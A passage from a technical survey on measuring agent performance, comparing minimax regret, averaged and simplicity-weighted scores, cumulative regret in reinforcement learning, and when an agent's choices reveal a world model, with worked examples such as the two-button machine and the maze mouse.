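Under maximin, finding an engineer is the better choice because its worst result is 0.2, compared with 0.1 for the repair. Under minimax regret, the repair is better because it never falls more than 0.1 short of the better choice, while finding an engineer for a new machine falls 0.6 short. The repair also has the higher uniform average, 0.53 compared with 0.27. If new and worn machines were equally common, finding an engineer would have the higher average only if more than about 82% of machines were seized.

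Maximin compares the policies only on the seized machine, where neither does well. If the environment class contained a machine that no policy could fix, every policy's lowest payoff would be zero. Every policy would then be optimal under maximin, so a premise based on that rule would exclude none of them. The unfixable machine would not affect a comparison by minimax regret, because every policy would achieve the best possible result on it and so have zero regret there.

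The robot can reduce its largest regret further by randomising. If it attempts the repair with probability 6/7, its expected regret is 0.086 on a new machine, 0.086 on a seized one and less on a worn one. This works only if the adversary picks the machine before the robot makes its random choice.

### Training against an adversary

Machine-learning researchers use minimax regret to train agents in a method called unsupervised environment design. One program, the teacher, generates training environments, or levels, on which the agent has high regret. The agent trains on those levels, and the teacher then looks for new ones. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that regret is a useful target because an agent has little regret on easy levels, where it succeeds, or on unsolvable ones, where the best policy fails too. The levels with the highest regret are therefore difficult but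 solvable.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of training with training for the best average performance. Its main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In almost all the training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that always runs to the corner will do well in training but fail when the cheese is elsewhere. This is goal misgeneralisation, because the mouse can still find its way around a new maze but pursues the wrong goal.

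Suppose success is worth 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes. The corner-seeking mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that comes within 0.01 of the best average may produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this in general. They also prove that if a policy can observe the level and comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret, it is within ε of optimal under every distribution of levels. The corner-seeking mouse can't meet that standard for small ε, because an adversary can put the cheese somewhere else. If a mouse does meet it, an observer can infer that its behaviour depends on where the cheese is, which a good average doesn't show.

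Their experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of informative levels, those on which the intended goal and the wrong one require different behaviour. Agents trained on levels drawn from a fixed distribution learned the wrong goal in two of the worlds until about 10% of levels were informative. In the third, 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods worked at 1% in the main cheese world. The strongest method, which edited existing levels and had access to the exact regret, was robust in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 was informative.

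That method did much worse when it had to estimate regret. The estimate compared the agent's latest return on a level with the highest return it had ever achieved there. In a world of keys and chests, an agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance on the informative levels, so the estimate missed much of the agent's regret. With this estimate, regret-based training did worse than training on the fixed distribution. A judge who measures regret against the best known policy will also underestimate it if that policy is not optimal.

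*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments. *TRACED* (2025) describes a common substitute based on how far an agent's results exceed its own predictions. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing approximations fail to identify challenging levels, a problem that grows with the size of the environment. They proposed a new approximation that identifies these levels better.

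Other researchers replace regret with learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This may be good for training, but it gives up the worst-case guarantee, because a solvable level on which the agent always fails gets no priority even though its regret is the highest possible.

### When every policy scores alike

Averages have a more basic problem if the distribution gives all environments equal weight. Suppose a robot chooses one of two buttons to press, then chooses again, and receives a reward of 0 or 1 after each press. An environment specifies the reward for each possible sequence of presses. There are two sequences of one press and four of two, so there are 2⁶ = 64 environments.

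The first press earns a reward in half of these environments. Whether or not it does, the second press earns one in half of the environments consistent with that result, so every policy averages a total of exactly 1. A policy that repeats a rewarded press and abandons an unrewarded one does no better than a policy that does the reverse, or one that always presses left. Measuring regret doesn't distinguish the policies either. Choosing the best policy separately for each environment would give an average of 1.59, so every policy has an average regret of 0.59.

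This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search and optimisation in the 1990s. If all environments are equally likely, past rewards carry no information about future ones, so learning is useless. Either every policy then scores at least r on average or none does, so the premise that an agent reaches this score implies nothing about its structure.

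Harwood and colleagues' theorem also starts from a uniform distribution over environments, but it does yield information. They assume the policy is optimal in its actual environment and use the distribution only to describe what the observer believed beforehand.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

An average can favour learning only if it gives more weight to environments with regularities. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair suggests measuring performance by expected utility, with each environment weighted according to something like its description length. A uniform weighting is possible if the class of environments is finite, but he would prefer an infinite class, and no uniform probability distribution exists over an infinite list.

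The best-known measure of this type comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to "robustly achieves goals". Their measure gives a policy π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments ν. V(π, ν) is the policy's expected total reward in ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. The policy with the highest score is the Bayes-optimal one, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows. That means it does best on average for someone whose prior probabilities are the weights. Its name is AIXI, and no program can compute it.

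The weights very strongly favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments need programs longer than 100 bits, but those with programs of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine the score. A policy could therefore fail in nearly every environment and still score well.

A lookup table can also score well. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a policy that stores AIXI's actions for the first k steps and then repeats one action forever. Discounting makes later rewards count for little. If each reward counts for 90% as much as the one before, a table covering 44 steps scores within 0.01 of the maximum. The table would need about 18 trillion rows even if the agent could receive only two different inputs per step, but its size doesn't affect the score.

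Any weighting that sums to 1 over an infinite class has this weakness. Suppose the combination locks from Cross's setting have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A table that opens only the first ten locks has an average failure rate below 0.001. Cross avoids the problem by giving every lock the same weight and letting the total grow without limit.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on the programming language, or formally on the reference machine, a universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, which doesn't matter for many purposes, but Leike and Hutter show that it matters a great deal here.

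In one environment, pressing red first gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and any other first press gives 0 forever. Some reference machine assigns this environment a weight of 0.999. Under that machine, every policy that presses red first scores above 0.999, whatever it does afterwards, and every other policy scores below 0.001. An AIXI built for an ordinary machine is among the worst policies here if it happens to press green first. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a reference machine under which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

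They also construct machines that punish any departure from a chosen policy, at any step. The heavily weighted environment behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, then gives no reward after the first deviation. An agent that follows the policy therefore never gets evidence about whether deviating would end its reward.

A third construction restores the no-free-lunch result. If the agent cares only about the first m steps, there is a machine on which all policies get the same average score. Every program for this machine begins with m bits that specify which of the agent's presses to swap. All m-bit strings are equally likely, so the agent's choices don't affect its average score.

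Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that such machines are unnatural choices, but report that attempts to define a natural machine have failed. Requiring that programs for an ordinary machine need only a short prefix to run on the new one would not exclude these machines, because the prefix is only ten bits long for a machine that enforces a chosen policy with a tolerance of 0.001. The prefix for translating in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple, and someone must still choose the ordinary machine first.

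The average depends on the reference machine, and dropping the weights doesn't solve the problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy some environment rewards it and punishes its rivals. A strict worst-case standard excludes every policy in this class because, as with the two lookalike buildings, no policy can keep its failure rate below one half in every environment.

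Altair's suggestion is less ambitious, because he would start with a particular class of environments and choose weights that suit it. He also wants an agent to be able to anticipate the weights, and says that incomputable ones seem unfair. This rules out the Legg–Hutter weights, since no algorithm computes K for every environment. The length of a description in a fixed language would be computable but would still depend on the language.

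### Average regret over the probe goals

The distribution is easier to choose when there is one environment and the tasks are probe goals. With N trials of the green button on the two-button machine, there is one probe goal for each threshold k from 0 to N. Suppose the operator's failure rate, averaged over these N + 1 goals with equal weight, is ε. We can then calculate how well the operator's first presses reveal the restart probability P.

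Nayebi's estimate of P is essentially the sum of the operator's probabilities of pressing red, divided by N. If the operator is optimal, the estimate is accurate to within a term of order 1/N. If the operator makes the worse bet at some k with probability w, the sum changes by at most w. It remains to bound the sum of these worse-bet probabilities over all k.

- If the better bet has a chance of at least 2/3, the worse bet succeeds at most half as often. The failure rate on that goal is then at least w/2, so the values of w on all such goals add up to at most 2ε(N + 1).
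- If the better bet has a chance below 2/3, a small failure rate hardly limits w, so assume that the operator always gets these bets wrong. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, they all lie within √2 standard deviations of the mean number of restarts, and there are at most about √(2N) of them.

Adding the two limits and dividing by N gives

|P̂ − P| ≤ 2ε + √2/√N + a term of order 1/N.

Nayebi proves a bound of the same form for the average error over all transitions, and one choice of a free parameter in his theorem gives these coefficients. Dividing the bets at 9/10 instead of 2/3 changes the bound to 1.125ε + 3/√N. With long enough goals, the guaranteed error can therefore approach ε but can't go below it.

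Suppose P is 0.3 and N is 1,000. An optimal operator switches from red to green at k = 300. Another operator switches at 350, so it makes the wrong bet on 50 of the 1,001 goals, and its average failure rate is about 0.04. Its first presses are the same as those of an optimal operator on a machine with P = 0.35, so no analysis of them could reveal that P is 0.3. If the operator keeps switching at 35% of N as the goals get longer, its average failure rate stays below about 0.05, but the error in the estimate of P never shrinks.

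A worst-case standard excludes this operator. At k = 349 it bets on at least 350 restarts, which has a probability of about 4 in 10,000, so its failure rate on that goal is above 0.999. The table compares an average failure rate of 0.05 with the worst-case theorem of Richens and colleagues, for a deterministic policy and a very lenient δ of 0.9. The table omits the term of order 1/N.

| Trials N | Largest error, worst-case δ = 0.9 | Largest error, average ε = 0.05 |
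|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.145 |
| 100,000 | 0.0046 | 0.104 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.100 |

For deterministic policies, any worst-case δ below 1 lets the error shrink to zero as N grows. The advantages of the averaged bound are that it covers randomised policies at any failure rate and still applies when a policy fails completely on a few goals, as trained agents often do.

### Which tasks the average covers

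A low failure rate is much less impressive when it is averaged over every transition in a large environment. For each state and action, the probabilities of all next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 20 states the average transition probability is 1/20. Suppose a policy always bets on "at most k", as if none of the transitions ever happened. For a transition with probability P, it is wrong on roughly a fraction P of the thresholds, so its average failure rate is at most about 0.05 with 20 states and about 0.001 with 1,000.

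This policy ignores the environment. Nayebi's theorem still holds for it, because estimating every probability as zero gives an average error of 1/20 in the smaller environment. But an average failure rate over all transitions is evidence of a world model only if it is well below one divided by the number of states. Nayebi's theorems for partially observed environments exclude lopsided tests like this one by requiring each of the two answers to be clearly right for some minimum share of the bets.

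A high average over all goals of a given depth guarantees nothing. The two-button machine has four combinations of state and button, which form 16 possible sets. A sub-goal names one of these sets and one of three times (now, next or eventually), so there are 48 sub-goals and 48³ = 110,592 sequences of three. An either-or goal can combine any selection of these sequences. This gives about 2^110,592 goals, a number with more than 33,000 digits, if goals count as different when their lists of sequences differ. Sixteen of these goals are enough to probe all the machine's transitions with one trial each, and an operator could fail all 16 without measurably changing its average.

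Almost all the other goals are also trivial. Any given combination of state and button is in 8 of the 16 sets, so whatever the operator does in its first three steps satisfies at least 8³ = 512 of the sequences. A goal chosen at random leaves out all 512 with probability 2^−512. Every policy therefore has an average failure rate below 10^−154, and the average can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one. The theorem of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because its standard applies to every goal, including the probe goals, however few they are.

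When the failure rate is averaged over a mixed set of tasks, the guarantee depends on how much weight the probe goals have. If they have 1% of the weight, an overall average failure rate of 0.001 guarantees only that the average failure rate on the probe goals is at most 0.1. The observer's estimate of a restart probability could then be off by 0.1, even with very long goals.

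## Fixed policies and policies that learn

Performance can also be averaged over time. An operator who presses the wrong buttons for a week and the right ones for the rest of the year has a good yearly average but would fail a test on the first day. A premise must therefore specify whether the policy has to do well from the start or may first learn by trial and error.

A learning algorithm is still a policy. Its behaviour changes as its history grows, but the rule that maps histories to actions stays the same. In Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the agent knows its task but has to infer which environment it is in. Even if it sees the full state, its history can be useful because past transitions help identify the environment.

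### Agents that know what has changed

The causal theorems concern agents that do well as soon as their environment changes. Richens and Everitt distinguish between applying existing knowledge to the changed environment and retraining in it, and they study only the first. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have had a new treatment, and can't learn its effects by making random decisions and watching what happens.

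Their agent also receives the identity of the shift as an input. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an agent this way, as a map from shifts to policies. In its example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from instrument reports. If a shift affects the wind measurement, an agent that is optimal under every shift stops repeating the report of "no wind" and relies on the other instruments or on its prior.

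Most agents are not told what shift has occurred, but Richens and Everitt argue that their theorem covers them too. An agent that meets the regret bound without knowing the shift would also meet it with that knowledge, since it could ignore the extra input. The same is true of an agent that guesses the shift from its observations.

The argument is valid for agents that meet the bound immediately, but there may be no such agents. Some of the shifts in the theorem's list hide the agent's observations. Suppose someone has either flooded the track or kept it dry, and the driver can't see the weather or the track. The driver must therefore take the road with the same probability in both cases. Taking the road loses 5 minutes if the track is dry, and taking the track loses 15 if it is flooded. The best compromise is to take the road three times in four, which loses 3.75 minutes on average in either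 case, so no uninformed driver can satisfy a bound below that.

A driver who learns can do much better over a longer period. Suppose each shift lasts a year and keeps the track either muddy or dry throughout. The driver tries the track on the first day and takes the road from then on if the trip took 40 minutes. The driver loses at most 15 minutes over the year, or about 2.5 seconds a day. The driver doesn't need to know that rain causes mud, and takes the same route on the first day under every shift. Richens and Everitt's argument doesn't cover this driver, who meets the bound only on average over the year.

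An observer could still apply the theorem to the routes that such drivers settle on under every possible shift. As Richens and Everitt explain in discussing transfer learning, a policy learned from data is a function of that data, so the training data and the data from all the shifted environments would together have to determine the causal model. This conclusion is about the combined data, which no single driver needs to have seen in full.

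Yamin and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their theorem, which is about memory, and the earlier ones, which recover a world model by giving the agent different tasks or shifts as inputs. Their agent gets no such inputs, so any information about the environment must be in its memory of its own experience.

### Regret that adds up

Cumulative regret measures how much reward a learner loses while it learns. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it after T steps as

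Δ(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve and r_t is the reward at step t.

On the first machine in the earlier table, the best policy keeps the machine running about 86% of the time. If each running step earns a reward of 1, an operator who keeps the machine running for 700 of the first 1,000 steps has a regret of 157. An operator who always presses red keeps it running 75% of the time, so their regret grows by about 0.107 per step forever. A learner whose regret after T steps is 5√T has more regret at first, but less after about 2,200 steps. After 10 million steps, its average regret is 0.0016 per step.

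Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per step tends to zero. As a premise, sublinear regret requires near-perfect performance in the long run but allows any number of mistakes in a fixed initial period.

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker standard. It requires the learner's expected future reward to approach the best still achievable from its present position. Past losses don't count, even if they have permanently reduced what is achievable. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves a version of it for an agent that repeatedly samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one.

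### Learning with and without a transition model

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, learns an explicit model by counting how often each action in each state has led to each next state and using the counts to estimate the transition probabilities. It then picks the environment with the highest achievable average reward among all those statistically compatible with the data, and follows a near-optimal policy for it. Whenever the number of times it has taken some action in some state doubles, it updates the estimates and chooses again. This optimism makes the algorithm explore, because an action it has rarely tried might still be very good.

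For an environment with S states and A actions, the regret of UCRL2 is at most

34 × D × S × √(A T log(T/p))

with probability at least 1 − p. Here D is the diameter, which measures how hard it is to get around. The algorithm can move from any state to any other in at most D steps on average if it uses the right policy for that pair. On the two-button machine, D is 5, because a running machine takes five presses of red on average to stop.

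The bound is very loose for small T. With p = 0.05, it guarantees nothing about the machine for the first few million presses. After a billion presses, it guarantees an average loss of at most 0.074 per step. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, once T is large enough, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some environment, so worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T.

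A modified UCRL2 can also cope with unannounced changes. If the environment changes at most ℓ − 1 times, the algorithm restarts at steps fixed in advance, and its regret grows in proportion to ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. With nine changes, for example, the hundredth restart comes at step 10,000 and the next about 300 steps later. The average regret per step still tends to zero, although the algorithm discards everything it has learned at each restart and never learns how the environments are related.

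Q-learning achieves low regret without estimating transition probabilities at all. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, study a version for tasks that restart every H steps. It stores one value for each combination of state, action and step, which estimates the total reward still to come. After each step, the algorithm moves the old value part of the way towards

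reward + value of the next state + bonus.

The bonus is proportional to 1/√t, where t is the number of times the algorithm has tried that combination, so it encourages actions the algorithm has seldom tried. The algorithm then discards the transition and keeps only the values and a few integers for each.

Jin and colleagues prove that the regret of their Q-learning algorithm is at most of order √(H³SAT), ignoring logarithms. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a factor of √H. In the same setting, the known bound for UCRL2 is worse, at √(H⁴S²AT) or more, although newer model-based algorithms do better. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 steps per episode, Q-learning stores about 500,000 values, while a table of transition probabilities has 500 million entries.

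Low cumulative regret at a single goal therefore does not require an explicit transition model. Even the Q-learner's entire memory might not be enough to reconstruct one. For example, if future reward is the same whether the machine is cold or jammed, the value of pressing green doesn't depend on how often pressing it switches the machine between those states.

### Two doors

In some environments, an agent can never recover from a single mistake. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives a simple example in which an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent can never come back. There are two possible environments, which differ in which door leads to the reward of 1.

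If the agent opens the left door with probability x, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − x)T in the first environment and xT in the second. The larger of these is at least T/2, so every such policy loses at least half a point per step on average in one of the two environments, however long the agent runs.

In the two lookalike buildings, an uninformed robot also fails half the time, but it could learn if it were allowed to try again. In this example, the agent gets its only evidence after the choice that matters, so knowing everything else about the two environments wouldn't help.

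No policy has sublinear regret in both environments, so a premise that requires it implies nothing. Asymptotic optimality implies nothing either, because every policy in this example satisfies it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent behind the bad door counts as successful, because all its remaining actions are equally good.

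Exploration makes this problem worse in environments with many such traps. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), algorithms designed for sublinear regret in sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they try random actions to learn their effects.

### Making the premise satisfiable

One fix is to exclude environments with irreversible mistakes. In a communicating environment, the agent can always return from a bad door and try the other. UCRL2 and the theorem of Richens and colleagues both require the environment to be communicating. Osband and Van Roy also list a weaker condition, "weakly communicating", which also allows states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does.

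*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* uses a condition called recoverability. The condition compares an agent that follows the worst possible policy until step t and then the best one with an agent that follows the best policy from the start, and requires the difference between their expected future rewards to shrink to zero as t grows.

Resets have a similar effect. If the agent returns to the two doors every 100 steps, it can open one, see the result and choose correctly in every later episode, losing at most 100 points in total. But a test with resets is weak evidence of how the agent would behave where mistakes are permanent.

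A third repair is to give the agent a prior over environments and require it to do as well as possible on average under that prior. Some policy can always meet this standard or come arbitrarily close. The benchmark becomes the best policy available without knowing the environment, which is also the benchmark in some tests of trained networks. Regret can still grow linearly under this standard: if the left door is the good one with probability 0.99, the best policy opens it and has expected regret 0.01T. If the two environments are equally likely, every policy has the same expected reward, so the premise still excludes no policy.

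A prior helps only if it reasonably describes the agent's situation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of problems for agents that are part of their environment, notes that existing optimality results for AIXI's actions assume the prior gives the true environment nonzero probability. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs may oscillate forever, and the agent may fail to identify causal structure.

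The agent could also ask for help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* lets it hand a decision to an adviser, and Plaut and colleagues let it ask a mentor what to do when its situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that the agent's regret relative to the mentor and its number of requests can both be sublinear, even with infinitely many states and no resets. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states. At the two doors, one request would be enough if the mentor knew the answer, and the agent's success would then be evidence of what the mentor knew.

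### A prior over shifts

The joint belief in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* starts from a prior over states and possible shifts. It gives the probability b(s, σ) that the environment is in state s and that shift σ has occurred. After the agent takes action a and observes o, the new belief in (s′, σ) is proportional to

Ω(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a; σ) b(s, σ),

where the sum runs over the previous states s.

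Suppose green restarts a stopped machine with probability 0.3 if the machine is sound and 0.1 if it is worn, and the operator thinks both equally likely. The operator presses green, and a lamp that signals whether the machine is running, and is right 90% of the time, lights up. The probability that the machine is worn falls from 50% to 35%. The probability that it is now running is 79% if it is sound but only 50% if it is worn. The operator therefore needs to track the state (running or stopped) and the shift (sound or worn) together, because separate beliefs about each would lose this connection.

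The agent may never be able to identify the shift exactly. In the paper's example, a fair coin starts to land heads three times in four. The shift might leave every head alone and turn half the tails into heads, or it might turn every tail into a head and half the heads into tails. The results look the same either way, so the difference doesn't matter to an agent that cares only about the results.

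This work shows how an agent could plan with a causal model and beliefs about shifts, but not that every agent that copes with unknown shifts must have them. Nayebi makes the same point about classical results on belief states, which show that optimal behaviour can be implemented with them but not that it requires them. The restarting version of UCRL2 has no beliefs about shifts and still achieves low average regret, though it may do badly for a long time after each change.

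### What a learner must contain

UCRL2's program is the same whether it controls a machine that restarts 30% of the time or one that restarts 90% of the time. As with the wall-follower's rule, nobody can infer the environment from the program. A structural conclusion about a learner could instead concern the contents of its memory after T steps, or the learning procedure itself.

Low regret implies something about a learner's memory. Suppose there are four two-button machines, each with a different optimal policy and a clear penalty for pressing the wrong button. A learner with low regret on all four must eventually press the right buttons on each most of the time. If its behaviour depends on the past only through its memory, that memory must usually differ between the four machines, which takes 2 bits. Harwood and colleagues found the same amount in a fixed optimal policy. These 2 bits don't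 include the transition probabilities, which UCRL2 stores and Q-learning doesn't.

Conclusions about the learning procedure are harder to reach. The regret theorems show that particular algorithms perform well, but a structural conclusion would require proving that all algorithms that perform this well share some feature. That feature can't be an explicit transition model, because UCRL2 uses one and Q-learning doesn't.

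Directed exploration is a better candidate. Jin and colleagues report that Q-learning can take exponentially long to learn if its values all start at zero and it explores by occasionally choosing a random action. Its regret can then grow in proportion to T for about A^(H/2) steps, or roughly a million with two actions and episodes of 40 steps. In a combination lock that gives no reward until it opens, for example, random presses almost never produce a long code. A bonus for untried actions avoids this problem. So a strong enough regret bound excludes at least one simple way of exploring, though this is far from proving that every efficient learner explores like UCRL2 or Q-learning with a bonus.

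### Freezing the learner

Training a learner until it performs well and then stopping the learning produces a competent fixed policy for the goal it trained on. That alone does not justify applying the theorem about many goals to the policy. *Provably Efficient Q-Learning with Low Switching Cost* (2019) picks a policy at random from all those a Q-learner used during training. The expected shortfall of this choice equals the learner's average regret per episode. For a machine with two states, two actions and episodes of 100 steps, the guarantee requires about 400 million episodes to reduce the shortfall to one step's reward, leaving out constants and logarithms.

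But this policy is competent only at the trained goal, from the starting state. It doesn't take a goal as input, so an observer can't give it the probe goals of Richens and colleagues. An observer might avoid this problem by freezing UCRL2 instead and using its table of transition probabilities to plan for any goal. The table would still be unreliable for states the learner had little reason to visit.

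Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step in a workshop and 0.5 for every step in a storeroom. If its regret after a million steps is 10,000, it has spent 20,000 steps in the storeroom. If the storeroom has 100,000 locations, at least 80,000 of them remain unvisited. Low regret at this goal limits how much of the storeroom the robot can explore. It doesn't require the robot to explore any of it, since a robot that never leaves the workshop has no regret.

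Once the robot is frozen, someone might ask it to fetch a part from a location it has never visited. Its chance of success could be zero even if the best policy would succeed 90% of the time, so its failure rate on that goal would be 1. This violates the theorem's premise, so the guarantee doesn't apply. If the planner assigned every untested door a 0.5 probability of opening, an observer who used the procedure anyway would recover 0.5 from the probe goals, even for a door that opens nine times in ten.

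Freezing does work if the training covers the probe goals themselves. Suppose that on every bet with 50 trials of the green button, a frozen policy's probability of success is within 0.1 of the best achievable. When the two bets differ by more than 0.2, it must choose the better one more than half the time. On the machine with a restart probability of 0.3, this determines which button it favours at every threshold except 14 and 15, just as a failure rate of 0.2 does for a randomised policy. An observer can therefore recover the restart probability about as accurately as from the randomised policy, even though the frozen policy learned its bets by trial and error.

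## Tests on trained networks in small environments

To check whether a trained agent meets a premise about regret, an evaluator has to compare its success with the best achievable. Nobody knows the best achievable success for most real tasks, but a computer can calculate it exactly in an environment with a few dozen states and known transition probabilities.

### Measuring regret goal by goal

The judge first fixes the environment and writes down its transition probabilities, then computes the best achievable probability of success, B, for each test goal. If a goal is a sequence of sub-goals, the best action depends on how many the agent has already completed, so the calculation treats each combination of state and progress as a separate situation. With 20 states and 100 sub-goals, there are 2,000 situations. The calculation starts from the last sub-goal and works backwards.

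The judge then finds the policy's own probability of success, s. If the policy's choices depend only on the state and its progress, a similar calculation gives s exactly. Otherwise the judge estimates s by running the policy many times and counting successes. The failure rate on that goal is 1 − s/B, and the judge reports the mean and the largest failure rate over the goals tested.

Exact calculation is essential for goals that are almost never achieved, such as 50 failed restarts in a row, because no practical number of runs would include a success.

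Both figures can be misleading if the judge tests only a sample of the goals. Suppose an operator of the machine that restarts 30% of the time switches at k = 20 instead of 15 on the 50-trial probe goals, and so makes the worse bet on five of the 51 goals. The mean failure rate is 0.06 and the largest is 0.91. A judge who tested only ten goals, chosen at random, would have a 32% chance of missing all five mistakes and measuring no regret.

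### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a judge runs a frozen policy once on each of N randomly drawn goals and sees no failures. If the policy's average probability of failure were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N (since ln 20 ≈ 3). The judge can then be 95% confident that the average probability of failure is at most about 3/N, which is 1% after 300 runs and 0.1% after 3,000. The same bound covers the average failure rate relative to the best policy, which is no higher.

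A record without failures does not bound the worst case. A policy that always fails at one goal in a million has a 99.97% chance of passing 300 runs. If there are M equally likely goals, the bound on the average failure rate implies that the policy fails at any single goal with probability at most 3M/N. This is informative only if N is larger than 3M, and with that many runs the judge could have tested every goal three times.

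Testing every goal is sometimes possible in a small environment. Probing every transition in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using bets with up to 600 thresholds each, requires only about 1.2 million goals. However, no judge could test all of the two-button machine's goals of depth 3.

The 3/N rule also requires goals that a good policy almost always achieves. If the better side of a bet has a probability of 0.55, even an optimal policy fails in 45% of runs. To tell a success rate of 0.55 from one of 0.50, the judge would then need either several hundred runs of that one goal or an exact calculation.

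### A planner that fails at some goals

Richens and colleagues measured regret in this way to see what happens when an agent violates their premise. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action has at most five possible outcomes in each state. Without that limit, almost any policy would eventually reach a given state. They trained ten agents at each of 11 trajectory lengths, from 500 to 10,000 steps, and each agent learned from a different trajectory of randomly chosen actions.

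The test goals came from the simplified algorithm mentioned earlier, and each was a bet between a run of successes and a run of failures. Richens and colleagues calculated the failure rate on every goal that the algorithm used. At every training length and goal depth, the failure rate on some goals was 1, the worst possible value, so their theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The algorithm still recovered a model of the environment, and the table gives the model's mean error for three of the training lengths.

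| Training steps | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

An agent can fail almost completely at one goal and still have a good model. Suppose an outcome of some action has a probability of 0.05. There is an 8% chance that the agent tries the action 50 times without seeing the outcome, and its model then gives the outcome a probability of zero. If the agent has to bet on the outcome either occurring in a single try or not occurring in 200 tries in a row, it chooses the 200 non-occurrences. That bet has about a 0.00004 probability of success, compared with 0.05 for the alternative, so the failure rate is 0.999, even though the model is wrong by only 0.05 on one transition.

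Richens and colleagues also report that the mean error fell roughly as 1/√n, the same rate as in their theorem. Here n is the greatest goal depth at which an agent's mean failure rate was no more than 0.04, and agents with more training reached greater depths. But when the same agent is asked about deeper goals, the error soon levels off, as each row of the table shows.

It levels off because the agent itself plans with a model whose transition probabilities it learned from its trajectory. To choose between r successes and m failures, it compares P^r with (1 − P)^m using its estimate of P. Deeper goals reveal that estimate more precisely but don't make it more accurate.

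The remaining errors are about what one would expect from the training data. In 10,000 random steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 tries is off by 0.032 on average, close to the 0.031 in the table. With 500 steps, or about five tries per combination, the expected error is 0.14, compared with 0.155 in the table.

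This match also suggests that the mean covers only outcomes that can occur, although Richens and colleagues describe it as covering every combination of state, action and outcome. If the mean included impossible outcomes, a model that gave every outcome a probability of zero would have a mean error of only 0.05, lower than that of the models recovered from agents with 3,000 training steps or fewer.

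The experiment shows that a world model can be recovered even when an agent does not meet the worst-case premise. A low average failure rate on the probe goals can be enough, as Nayebi's averaged theorem suggests. The experiment is also a fair test of the algorithm, which uses only the agent's choices. However, it is not evidence that competent agents acquire world models, because these agents were built with one. The conference poster by Richens and colleagues presents the experiment as a way of applying the theorem to real agents, but the theorem's conclusion was already known to hold for agents that plan with an explicit transition model.

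### Agents simulated from the optimum

Richens and Everitt's 2024 experiment on distribution shifts used simulated agents rather than trained ones. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which causes the other. In each environment, the agent made a single yes-or-no decision, like a doctor deciding whether to prescribe painkillers. For each shift, they computed the better decision. If the worse decision was still within the regret bound, the agent picked one of the two at random.

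The observer had to work out which of two variables causes the other, so guessing would be right half the time. The procedure was right in about 90% of environments when the regret bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift.

Trained agents may be harder to learn from, because their mistakes needn't be random. In the earlier example, a driver who is allowed some regret may take either route when the probability of rain is close to the true switch point. If the driver chooses at random near that point, the mistakes on either side of it tend to cancel out. A driver who always prefers the road in doubtful cases switches too early every time, so the observer overestimates how often rain makes the track muddy. Both drivers satisfy the same regret bound, but the simulation covers only drivers who choose at random.

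### Networks trained on many small tasks

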